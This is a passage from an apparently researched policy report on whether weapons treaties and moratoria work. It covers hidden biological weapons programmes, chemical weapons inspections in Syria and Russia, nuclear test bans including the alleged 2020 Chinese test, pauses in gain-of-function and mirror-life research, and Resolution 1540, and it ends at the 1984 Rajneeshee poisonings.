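Iraq had signed the BWC but not ratified it when it resumed work on biological weapons in 1985. By the Gulf War of January 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, though it used none of them. The ceasefire terms gave UN inspectors sweeping rights of access, but Iraq denied for four years that it had ever had an offensive biological programme. The inspectors made progress mainly by accounting for materials. Iraq had imported far more nutrient medium for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and it could not say where the rest had gone. In July 1995 it admitted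 producing biological agents, and after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected that August, it admitted putting them into weapons. Even in a defeated country, and with far more power than anyone has proposed for BWC inspectors, the UN teams took four years and relied on a defection to establish the basic facts.

South Africa joined the BWC in 1975 and began a secret programme called Project Coast in 1981. Wouter Basson, a cardiologist, ran it through front companies. Its scientists worked mostly on poisons and pathogens for killing the government's opponents and never built a weapon for mass attacks. American and British diplomats protested to South Africa in 1994. The public learned most of the details in 1998 from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes.

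The Soviet programme from 1975 to Pasechnik's defection, Iraq's from 1985 to 1995 and South Africa's from 1981 to 1994 add up to about 37 years of hidden work and three exposures. That is an exposure rate of roughly 8 percent a year, close to the 9 percent for the five secret nuclear programmes, even though the BWC had no inspectors. The true rates may differ more, because biological programmes are easier to hide and there may be others that nobody has found. As with the nuclear programmes, much of the exposure came from defectors and spies.

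Outsiders have also suspected many governments wrongly. The introduction to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) cites W. Seth Carus's review of 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Carus concluded that 23 had a programme or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 (about 40% of the 44) probably never had one. A wrongly suspected government can't call in inspectors to clear its name. Most of the 23 had dropped their programmes by the time they joined the BWC, so Betts's argument about the NPT may apply here too, since many governments gave up a weapon they had already stopped wanting.

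### Declarations that nobody checks

Members of the BWC have exchanged yearly declarations since 1987. The forms cover current research, disease outbreaks, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). The Soviet Union filed declarations in the late 1980s that left out its weapons programme.

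More states file confidence-building reports than before. *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), Richard Guthrie's report on a BWC meeting for CBW Events, lists 106 for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024. By 12 September 2025, the support unit had received another 108 from the treaty's 189 members. Thirty-five members had never filed one, down from 62 in 2020.

About 65 percent of the 2025 declarations were open only to other members, according to a presentation by the head of the support unit at the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Few governments seem to study other countries' declarations. The unit surveyed about 60 officials who handle BWC matters for their countries. Only 7 percent said they regularly read other countries' declarations, and 29 percent never looked at them. The head of the unit told delegates that the declarations were not designed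 for judging compliance and were no substitute for verification.

Between 1995 and 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added verification. Members would have declared their most relevant facilities, accepted occasional visits to them, and admitted investigators at short notice if another member alleged a breach. A permanent organisation similar to the OPCW would have run the system.

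The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Besides its argument about undeclared facilities, it worried about commercial secrets, as Wasil and colleagues note, and about exposing its own biodefence work. The negotiators worked by consensus, so one government could block the draft. A later report by CBW Events (2025) observes that the work could have continued without that rule, as several delegations wanted. But a protocol without the United States would not have covered the world's largest biotechnology industry.

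The American objection had some merit. Equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a biological programme doesn't need a large stockpile that inspectors could find. Visits that found nothing might have given a cheater undeserved credibility. But when the IAEA faced a similar problem in Iraq, governments responded by widening its inspectors' rights. Inspectors would have needed to find only enough programmes to make governments fear exposure, though nobody knows whether the protocol would have achieved that.

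### The talks in 2026

The BWC's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the end of its ninth session in August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because no delegation is committed to any paragraph until all of them accept the whole report. The remaining disputes include whether verification measures could be legally binding, which the United States has questioned. Delegates also disagree about export controls. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing.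 The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next review conference follows in 2027.

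Even if the BWC Working Group succeeded, inspections would not start soon. The October 2025 version of its *Draft final report of the Working Group* recommended creating another working group to develop verification measures. The new group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The draft also proposed adding three staff to the support unit, which now has four. At the August session, the chair suggested that the 2027 conference might put some of the current group's decisions into effect immediately.

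In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would help enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) treats this as an unexpected opening for the treaty. American officials presented the idea in Geneva that December but left many aspects unresolved, according to *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (CBW Events, 2025). The treaty's annual meeting that month opened and closed on the same day because Russia raised procedural objections.

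A member that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Russia made the first such request in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and the Council rejected the request. Since 1987 the UN secretary-general has also been able to investigate reported uses of biological or chemical weapons without the Council's approval, so no permanent member can veto an investigation. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked for a review of this arrangement, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

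### Destroying the chemical stockpiles

Chemical weapons inspectors could count declared stockpiles. Eight members of the CWC declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American, and OPCW inspectors verified that those countries destroyed all of it. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline.

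Some of this would have happened without the treaty. In 1985 Congress had ordered the US Army to destroy most of the American stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons. Inspectors helped by letting each government see that the other was disarming, which neither could do under the BWC.

China's record shows the same difference between the two treaties. It declared a small former chemical weapons programme in 1997, and by 2024 OPCW inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections to check that it was gone, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. China says it has never had an active biological weapons programme. The United States disputes this, and there is no inspectorate that could settle the dispute.

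Routine chemical weapons inspections cover the sites governments declare. Members of the convention can request a challenge inspection of any other site, but none did in its first 25 years. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The American government estimated 1,429 deaths, but other estimates were much lower. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the CWC within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had taken the last of them out of the country by June 2014.

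The attacks continued. In the fullest public count, published in 2019, Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin reported credible evidence of 336 chemical attacks during the war. They attributed 98 percent to the Syrian government and the rest to the Islamic State group. About 90 percent of the attacks came after Ghouta.

International investigators confirmed far fewer. The OPCW's fact-finding mission concluded that chemical weapons were used, or probably used, in about twenty cases, but it had no authority to name the attackers. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW could, and it blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two before a Russian veto ended its work in 2017. OPCW members then voted to let the organisation name attackers itself. By early 2024, its new team had blamed the government for five more attacks and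 Islamic State for one.

Investigators had therefore formally attributed nine attacks to the Syrian government, less than 3 percent of the number that Schneider and Lütkefend counted. The gap is due more to the difficulty of collecting proof in a war than to doubt that the other attacks happened. Fighting kept inspectors away from most sites, and attackers ambushed one of their convoys in 2014. Inspectors reached the site of the April 2018 attack on Douma two weeks after it happened. They also needed samples with a reliable record of who had collected and handled them.

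The convention did not stop Syria's chemical attacks, but it seems to have reduced the harm each one did and may have saved lives. About nine in ten attacks used chlorine, an industrial chemical that Syria could legally keep for civilian purposes and that usually kills far fewer people than sarin. Syria had evidently hidden some sarin too, because a sarin attack killed about 90 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the deadliest chemical attack after Ghouta. Syria would probably have had much more sarin to use if it had kept its declared stockpile. The threat of air strikes made Syria give up that stockpile, but the OPCW provided a way to remove it and check that it was gone.

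OPCW inspectors had never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors to return. The OPCW then said more than a hundred sites might have been part of the chemical programme, several times as many as Assad's government had declared.

### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found the discarded container. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but the organisation did not say who was responsible. British police charged three men whom they identified as Russian military intelligence officers,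 and Russia denied any involvement. In 2020, OPCW laboratories found that someone had used a similar nerve agent on the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

The OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile less than six months before the Salisbury attack. Its finding was correct but covered only what Russia had declared. Inspectors can make it much harder to keep an arsenal large enough for a war, but they have almost no chance of finding the small amount of nerve agent an assassin needs.

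### Why biological attacks are so rare

Large biological attacks by states were already rare before the BWC. Historians know of none between 1945 and 1975, when a government could legally own biological weapons and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use in war. There were smaller incidents, such as Israeli forces' contamination of wells in 1948. Comparing the years before and after 1975 therefore gives no evidence that the BWC made large attacks less frequent, but such attacks are too rare for the comparison to rule out an effect. Even if the chance of one had been 5.7 percent every year since 1975, the chance of seeing none would have been about one in twenty.

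Guthrie credits the BWC with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading widely. Michelle Bentley argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection that policymakers have paid too little attention to the taboo against these weapons. The Soviet, Iraqi and South African governments hid their programmes, which suggests that they expected other countries to be appalled, though they also had military reasons for secrecy. The taboo doesn't easily explain why biological attacks are rarer than chemical ones. The Geneva Protocol banned both, yet Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. Either governments are much more repelled by spreading disease than by using poison gas, or something else explains most of the difference.

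The poor military value of biological weapons is a better explanation. Gas can drive people out of a trench or a cellar within minutes, and Syria used chlorine alongside ordinary bombing to force people out of besieged districts. A disease takes days to work, depends on the weather and may not affect enough enemy soldiers to matter. A contagious one can also spread back to the attacker's population. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue in the same collection that pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential are useless for attack or deterrence because nobody could control them. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones.

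But the Soviet Union spent decades working on biological weapons even though it also had nuclear weapons. Some pathogens, including anthrax, rarely spread from person to person, so they pose less danger to the attacker's own side. And poor military value would not discourage someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible and had no territory to win or army to protect.

Fear of retaliation may have restrained Iraq in 1991. It had used gas against Iran, which had little ability to retaliate with gas, but it used neither chemical nor biological weapons against a coalition that included three nuclear powers. Before the war, the American secretary of state James Baker had warned Iraq's foreign minister of severe consequences if Iraq used them. Iraq may also have held back because coalition bombing had disrupted its forces, or Saddam Hussein may have been saving the weapons in case the coalition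 marched on Baghdad.

Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. Gregory Lewis, another contributor to the collection, regards attribution as only a partial deterrent. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, it took thirteen years to settle whether a known laboratory in the city had caused it. If an attacker expects a 20 percent chance of being identified, the punishment has to be more than five times as bad as the attack is useful to deter it. A threat of nuclear retaliation might deter a government, but not someone willing to die.

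### Tacit knowledge

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, offers an explanation that depends less on what governments want. It compares the American and Soviet programmes with smaller efforts in Iraq and South Africa, and draws on interviews with former weapons scientists. She argues that equipment and pathogens were easier to obtain than the tacit knowledge needed to work with living organisms, which are fragile and can behave differently from one laboratory to the next. Scientists usually gain this knowledge by working beside someone who already has it. Teams hold much of it collectively and can lose it when a few members leave.

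One of her main examples is Stepnogorsk, a plant that received written procedures for an anthrax weapon Soviet military scientists had already developed. Experienced staff moved there to help, but reproducing the weapon still took years. Iraq had plenty of money and some foreign-trained scientists, but by 1991 it had built only crude weapons that would probably have worked badly. In South Africa, managers kept researchers apart for secrecy, which gave them little chance to learn from one another.

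These cases suggest that a treaty without inspectors can still hinder weapons programmes by making governments hide them. A government hiding a programme can't recruit openly, and it splits its scientists into small groups and limits what they may discuss. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that such secrecy slows learning. The BWC may have made some programmes less effective even though it failed to prevent them. A study that only recorded whether each state had a programme would miss this effect.

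The tacit knowledge argument rests on only a handful of programmes, which also suffered from bad management, political interference and, in Iraq's case, a war. The Soviet Union overcame most of the difficulties with enough people and time. A lack of tacit knowledge also can't explain why the Soviet Union never used the weapons it made. Poor military value and fear of retaliation are more convincing reasons. Lack of skill explains more about weaker states and about groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to kill people with biological weapons. The argument is also consistent with the American anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI traced to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

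In her essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies similar reasoning to deterrence. Some governments hope to discourage attackers by telling them that good medical defences would make an attack futile. She warns that these defences are generally weak, so the message could tempt states and terrorist groups to attack. She would rather persuade them that biological weapons cost too much for what they achieve.

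### How the weapons shaped the treaties

Comparing the two conventions can't isolate the effect of inspection, because differences between the weapons help explain why only one treaty has inspectors. Tristan Volpe argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection that biotechnology falls into a "dead zone" for verifiable arms control agreements because it is spread throughout the civilian economy and outsiders have trouble telling military work from peaceful work. Chemical arsenals were large and took years to destroy, so inspectors had much more to see. Many of the BWC's founders also thought biological weapons were of little use, which made it easier for them to accept a treaty without inspectors. Low demand may therefore be one cause of both the weak treaty and the small number of attacks.

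Comparing chemical attacks before and after the CWC took effect in 1997 avoids some of these problems, but there are few wars to compare. Between 1945 and 1997, Egypt used chemical weapons extensively in Yemen and Iraq did so in the 1980s, about one campaign every 26 years. Syria's is the only campaign on that scale in the 29 years since. This record is consistent with the CWC having halved the rate or left it unchanged.

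Inspectors might expose a future programme like the Soviet one sooner, but they might not make biological attacks by states much rarer, since states have had little use for such attacks. Inspection would do more to reduce attacks if biological weapons became easier to make or more useful in war, because fewer governments would then have their own reasons to avoid them.

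## Moratoria on weapons tests and hazardous research

Chemical wars are too rare to show whether the Chemical Weapons Convention reduced their number. Nuclear tests are easier to study because governments carried out about two thousand of them and then almost stopped in the 1990s. This is the clearest case of a dangerous activity that declined while states were agreeing to give it up. It is only indirect evidence about attacks, though, because a government that stops testing keeps its weapons and may be just as willing to use them.

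### Fewer nuclear tests

Eight countries have carried out 2,056 known nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Period | Tests | Tests per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 1950s | 291 | 29 |
| 1960s | 706 | 71 |
| 1970s | 550 | 55 |
| 1980s | 439 | 44 |
| 1990–96 | 53 | 8 |
| 1997–2026 | 10 | 0.3 |

In May 1998, India and Pakistan each conducted two of the ten tests since 1996. North Korea conducted the other six, one each in 2006, 2009, 2013 and 2017, and two in 2016. Several devices exploded at the same moment count as one test here. More than nine years have passed since the last test, the longest gap since testing began in 1945.

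Earlier moratoria were much less successful. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing late in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. There were no tests in 1959 and three in 1960, all by France, which had made no such promise. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed two weeks later, and 1962 had 178 tests, the most of any year. The moratorium postponed tests without reducing their number, since the average for 1959 to 1962 was 63 a year, compared with 57 in the four years before.

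In 1963 the same three governments agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. This greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but they moved their tests underground, and the world averaged 67 tests a year from 1964 to 1969. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests unilaterally in August 1985. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987, conducting 23 tests that year.

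The nuclear testing moratoria of the 1990s lasted. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990 and announced a moratorium a year later. The US Congress imposed a nine-month halt in 1992, and no president has tested since. France suspended its tests in 1992, resumed in 1995 for a final series of six, and then stopped permanently. China held its last known test in July 1996, two months before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature.

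### A treaty that is not in force

The CTBT prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty.

The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway, because the signatories set up a preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, to build and run it. By February 2026 it had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, according to the CTBTO (2026). They use four methods:

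- Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, which usually produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake slides rock sideways and produces more shear waves.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.
- Infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air.
- Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect gases such as xenon, which can leak from an underground test. These can prove that an explosion was nuclear.

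Analysts locate an event by comparing when its waves reach different stations. Radioactive traces can take much longer to arrive. Stations in Japan and Russia detected xenon from North Korea's 2013 test about 55 days after the explosion.

The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and it detected all six North Korean tests (Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). For smaller explosions, the treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections, but neither is available until the treaty takes effect. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve an inspection, a stricter requirement than the Chemical Weapons Convention sets for a challenge inspection.

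### Why testing stopped

The number of nuclear tests fell from 57 in 1984 to 8 in 1992, before negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had begun and before most of its verification network existed. The verification system therefore cannot explain most of the decline, although Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, credits it with establishing a global norm against testing (Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*).

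The end of the Cold War better explains the fall in testing in those years. The superpowers had less need for new warheads, and the Soviet government faced large protests near its main test site in Kazakhstan. More than half of the fall had happened by the end of 1989, but relations between the superpowers had been improving since the mid-1980s.

The United States built up its programme for maintaining warheads without explosions after it had stopped testing, so computer simulation came too late to have caused the American halt. Simulation helps explain why the halt has lasted, however, because American laboratories can combine it with data from more than a thousand past tests. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, argue that other countries would gain more than the United States if testing resumed, because they have more left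 to learn.

The treaty's own effect is easiest to see in France and China. They carried out all 13 of the world's tests from 1993 to 1996, about three a year, and both stopped just before the treaty opened for signature. China had tested only 45 times and was still modernising its arsenal, so it gave up more by stopping than the United States did. At that pace, the two countries would have carried out nearly a hundred more tests by now. But they might well have slowed down without a treaty, and the approaching deadline probably encouraged them to finish testing while they could.

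Countries that had not signed conducted all ten later tests. As with the NPT, this could be a selection effect. North Korea, for example, had a strong reason to test because it had no data from earlier tests.

The number of nuclear-armed states rose from eight in 1996 to nine, even though testing declined. A country can build a simple bomb without testing it. The United States never tested the design it used on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six weapons without a nuclear test. A test ban mainly makes it harder to develop smaller or more powerful warheads, and nobody knows how much that changes the yearly rate of nuclear war.

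### The alleged Chinese test

On 6 February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western desert. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, said China had also prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He alleged it had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

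The CTBTO's stations did record two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but the organisation could not tell what caused them. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR put them at the equivalent of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. NORSAR found the waves consistent with either an explosion or a small earthquake. Only one station, in Kazakhstan, had a usable recording, so NORSAR could not determine the exact location.

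Decoupling, or muffling the blast, makes it hard to rule out a much larger explosion. In rock, it can make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to an American scientific review cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). An apparent 3 to 15 tonnes could therefore come from a decoupled test of 60 to 600 tonnes. The seismic signal is consistent with the American claim, but it could also have come from an earthquake.

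Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. China could have used another part of the site, or the test could have left nothing visible from above. An analyst quoted in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) takes the accusation seriously, partly because Lop Nur has been so active for years. The United States may have secret intelligence, but the public evidence leaves the question open.

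If the test did happen, it would show that a government can cheat below the network's detection limit and learn something useful. The review Liang cites found that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could improve some warhead designs. The count of zero Chinese tests since 1996 is therefore reliable only for larger explosions.

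The United States accuses Russia of conducting very small nuclear tests, which Russia denies. The dispute is hard to resolve partly because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) does not define a nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) maintains that the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT all understand it as any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. But Rodgers and Bermudez think there is still no agreed definition and want those governments to negotiate one.

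### The threats to resume

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia's defence minister soon proposed preparing for tests at Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic site that he said could be ready at short notice. In November 2026 Russia's envoy in Vienna again warned that Moscow would respond if other countries resumed testing, according to Lenta.ru's *В МИД предупредили об ответе на возобновление ядерных испытаний другими странами* (2026).

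By then, nobody had openly resumed testing. The United States set off an underground blast in Nevada on 30 September, but it used ordinary chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of decoupled tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). The Trump administration has also been pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). Such visits could partly replace the inspections that the treaty can't yet provide. The existing monitoring network has money problems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

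The nuclear powers' decisions to test are closely linked, so the low rate of testing over the last thirty years may be a poor guide to the next few years. If the United States held five tests and Russia and China each responded with five, those fifteen tests would outnumber all those since 1996. The return to testing in 1961 shows how quickly testing can resume.

### Pauses in biological research

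Scientists and governments have also paused experiments that might create dangerous organisms. Nobody has a reliable count of these experiments, so it is much harder to tell whether a pause reduced their number.

| Activity | Who had to stop | Duration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Scientists worldwide, by request | About seven months | Safety rules |
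| Making bird flu spread between mammals, 2012 | Flu researchers who made a pledge | One year | New safety and funding rules |
| Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Recipients of US federal money | 38 months | Case-by-case review |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, 2025 | Recipients of US federal money | Until a new policy | The policy was due in September 2025 |
| Creating mirror life, 2024 | Nobody; scientists urged others not to begin | No end date | Talks on where to draw the line |

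In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different sources. One kind would give bacteria new toxin genes or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The few laboratories able to do this work appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced most of the pause with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded.

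The later rules were harder to keep once teams were racing to produce human insulin. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. In 1978 a Harvard team that needed a high-security laboratory and could not get one at home took its work to Porton Down, a British military research site with strict precautions.

The 1974 request had no effect on secret weapons work. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was building up Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering in its weapons programme. The NIH began to relax its rules within a few years because the experiments had proved safer than many had feared, so the pause probably prevented few accidents, if any.

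### Dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The following January, 39 flu researchers promised to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The US government announced a wider pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects but later let ten of them continue. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a panel review of such proposals before funding.

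Laboratories without American funding could continue throughout the pause, and its definition left room for some funded work too. Whether a project was covered could depend heavily on how an official read the grant proposal. In 2016 the NIH agreed that a project combining parts of different bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause. The NIH has since said that the viruses in that project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

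Trump's May 2025 order was stricter. It paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home until a new policy was ready, and directed agencies to end that funding in countries such as China and Iran, and wherever oversight was inadequate. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. That July the NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The government missed its September deadline for the new policy. The order also called for a plan for research done without federal money, which the pause did not cover.

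### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check, might fail to recognise such an organism. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. They urged researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

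Several of these scientists had once hoped to create mirror life. They thought it was at least a decade away, so they gave up little by stopping early. They also wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these may make longer-lasting drugs. It is harder to decide which steps in between to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins, would help manufacture such drugs but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer.

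### When a pause holds

The effect of a moratorium depends heavily on the number of participants. Five governments carried out almost all nuclear tests before 1996, and each could monitor the others. Pathogen research involves laboratories in many countries, so a pause by one funder can stop at most the share of the work it pays for. If that share is 40 percent and a quarter of it moves to other funders, the total falls by only 30 percent.

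Secrecy makes this worse. Seismometers can detect a large underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, while only a few people may know about a laboratory experiment. Scientists who want to publish or keep their grants still have reason to respect a pause, but those incentives don't apply in a covert weapons laboratory.

How much researchers lose by waiting can also change during a pause. American weapons designers with good computers lost little, as did biologists in 1974, who waited only a few months. Biologists had much more to lose once they could win fame and profit from insulin, and the same may happen in AI development, where companies compete for customers. Mirror life is easier to give up now, when nobody can make it, than it would be after a company had built most of the parts.

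An attacker would probably ignore any of these moratoria, but a research pause can still make misuse less likely if it keeps scientists from working out and publishing a method that an attacker could copy. The effect would be greatest for mirror life, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. None can be released if nobody learns how to make one, though a single secret programme could still develop the method.

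## Attacks and attempts by groups and individuals

A cult or terrorist group has no reason to respect a research moratorium and has signed no treaty. Nonproliferation treaties can constrain it only through governments, which can guard materials, control exports and imprison people who try to make weapons.

For nuclear weapons, this indirect route addresses much of the risk. Litwak (2020) points out in *Managing Nuclear Risks* that a group can buy, steal or build a bomb only if some government helps or loses control of its weapons or fissile material. Biological and chemical weapons don't depend on governments in this way, because their materials are much easier to obtain.

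### Guards, criminal law and Resolution 1540

*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. By the IAEA's measures of 25 kilograms of uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, that is enough for more than 100,000 bombs. A thief needs only a tiny fraction of this stock, so guards have to succeed almost every time, whereas inspectors can deter a government even if they would miss most secret programmes.

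The treaties leave most of the guarding to individual states. The main one, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, at first dealt mostly with civilian material in international transport. An amendment that took effect in 2016 extended it to storage and use within each country, but it still excludes military stocks. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) states that responsibility for nuclear security rests entirely with each state. The agency advises governments that ask, and it completed five advisory missions on physical protection in the year to June 2025. By then, 153 states had promised to follow a code of conduct for the radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use, but the code is not legally binding.

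The biological and chemical weapons conventions require member states to prohibit their citizens from doing what the states themselves have renounced. Some took a long time to do so. The United States joined the BWC in 1975 but did not make it a federal crime for private citizens to have biological weapons until 1990.

Governments gave groups and individuals much less attention than states until 11 September 2001. Proliferation to nonstate actors was not on the international agenda before then, as Ahlström writes in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, even though a Japanese cult had already released nerve agent in Tokyo. In April 2004 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) tried to close the gap. It requires every state to:

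- refrain from helping any nonstate actor to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- outlaw making, acquiring, moving or using such weapons, as well as attempting, assisting or financing any of this;
- account for related materials and guard them;
- police its borders and control exports, including goods that only pass through the country.

The resolution is legally binding on all UN members, as Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains, so it applies to India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. The Council could also adopt it much faster than governments could have negotiated a treaty. But the resolution requires "appropriate effective" measures without defining them, and it sets no penalty for a government that does nothing.

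By March 2026, 185 states had reported on what they had done to comply, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), but these reports overstate how much protection exists. A UN background paper cited by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022) found that states had recorded 61 percent of the possible measures for nuclear weapons, 58 percent for chemical weapons and 50 percent for biological weapons. In Southeast Asia, a hub for trade in electronics and machinery, only six of the eleven ASEAN members have national export control laws, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

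The Security Council committee that oversees the resolution should have nine experts but had six in March. The United States wants to give them more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. A full review is due by December 2027.

The three best-known attacks by groups or individuals all happened before Resolution 1540 was adopted in 2004. They are evidence of what the older treaties achieved, but not of whether the resolution works.

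### The Rajneeshee poisonings

In the autumn of 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon. This was a trial run for a plan to win that November's county election by making other voters too ill to vote. It made 751 people ill and put at least 45 in hospital, but nobody died.

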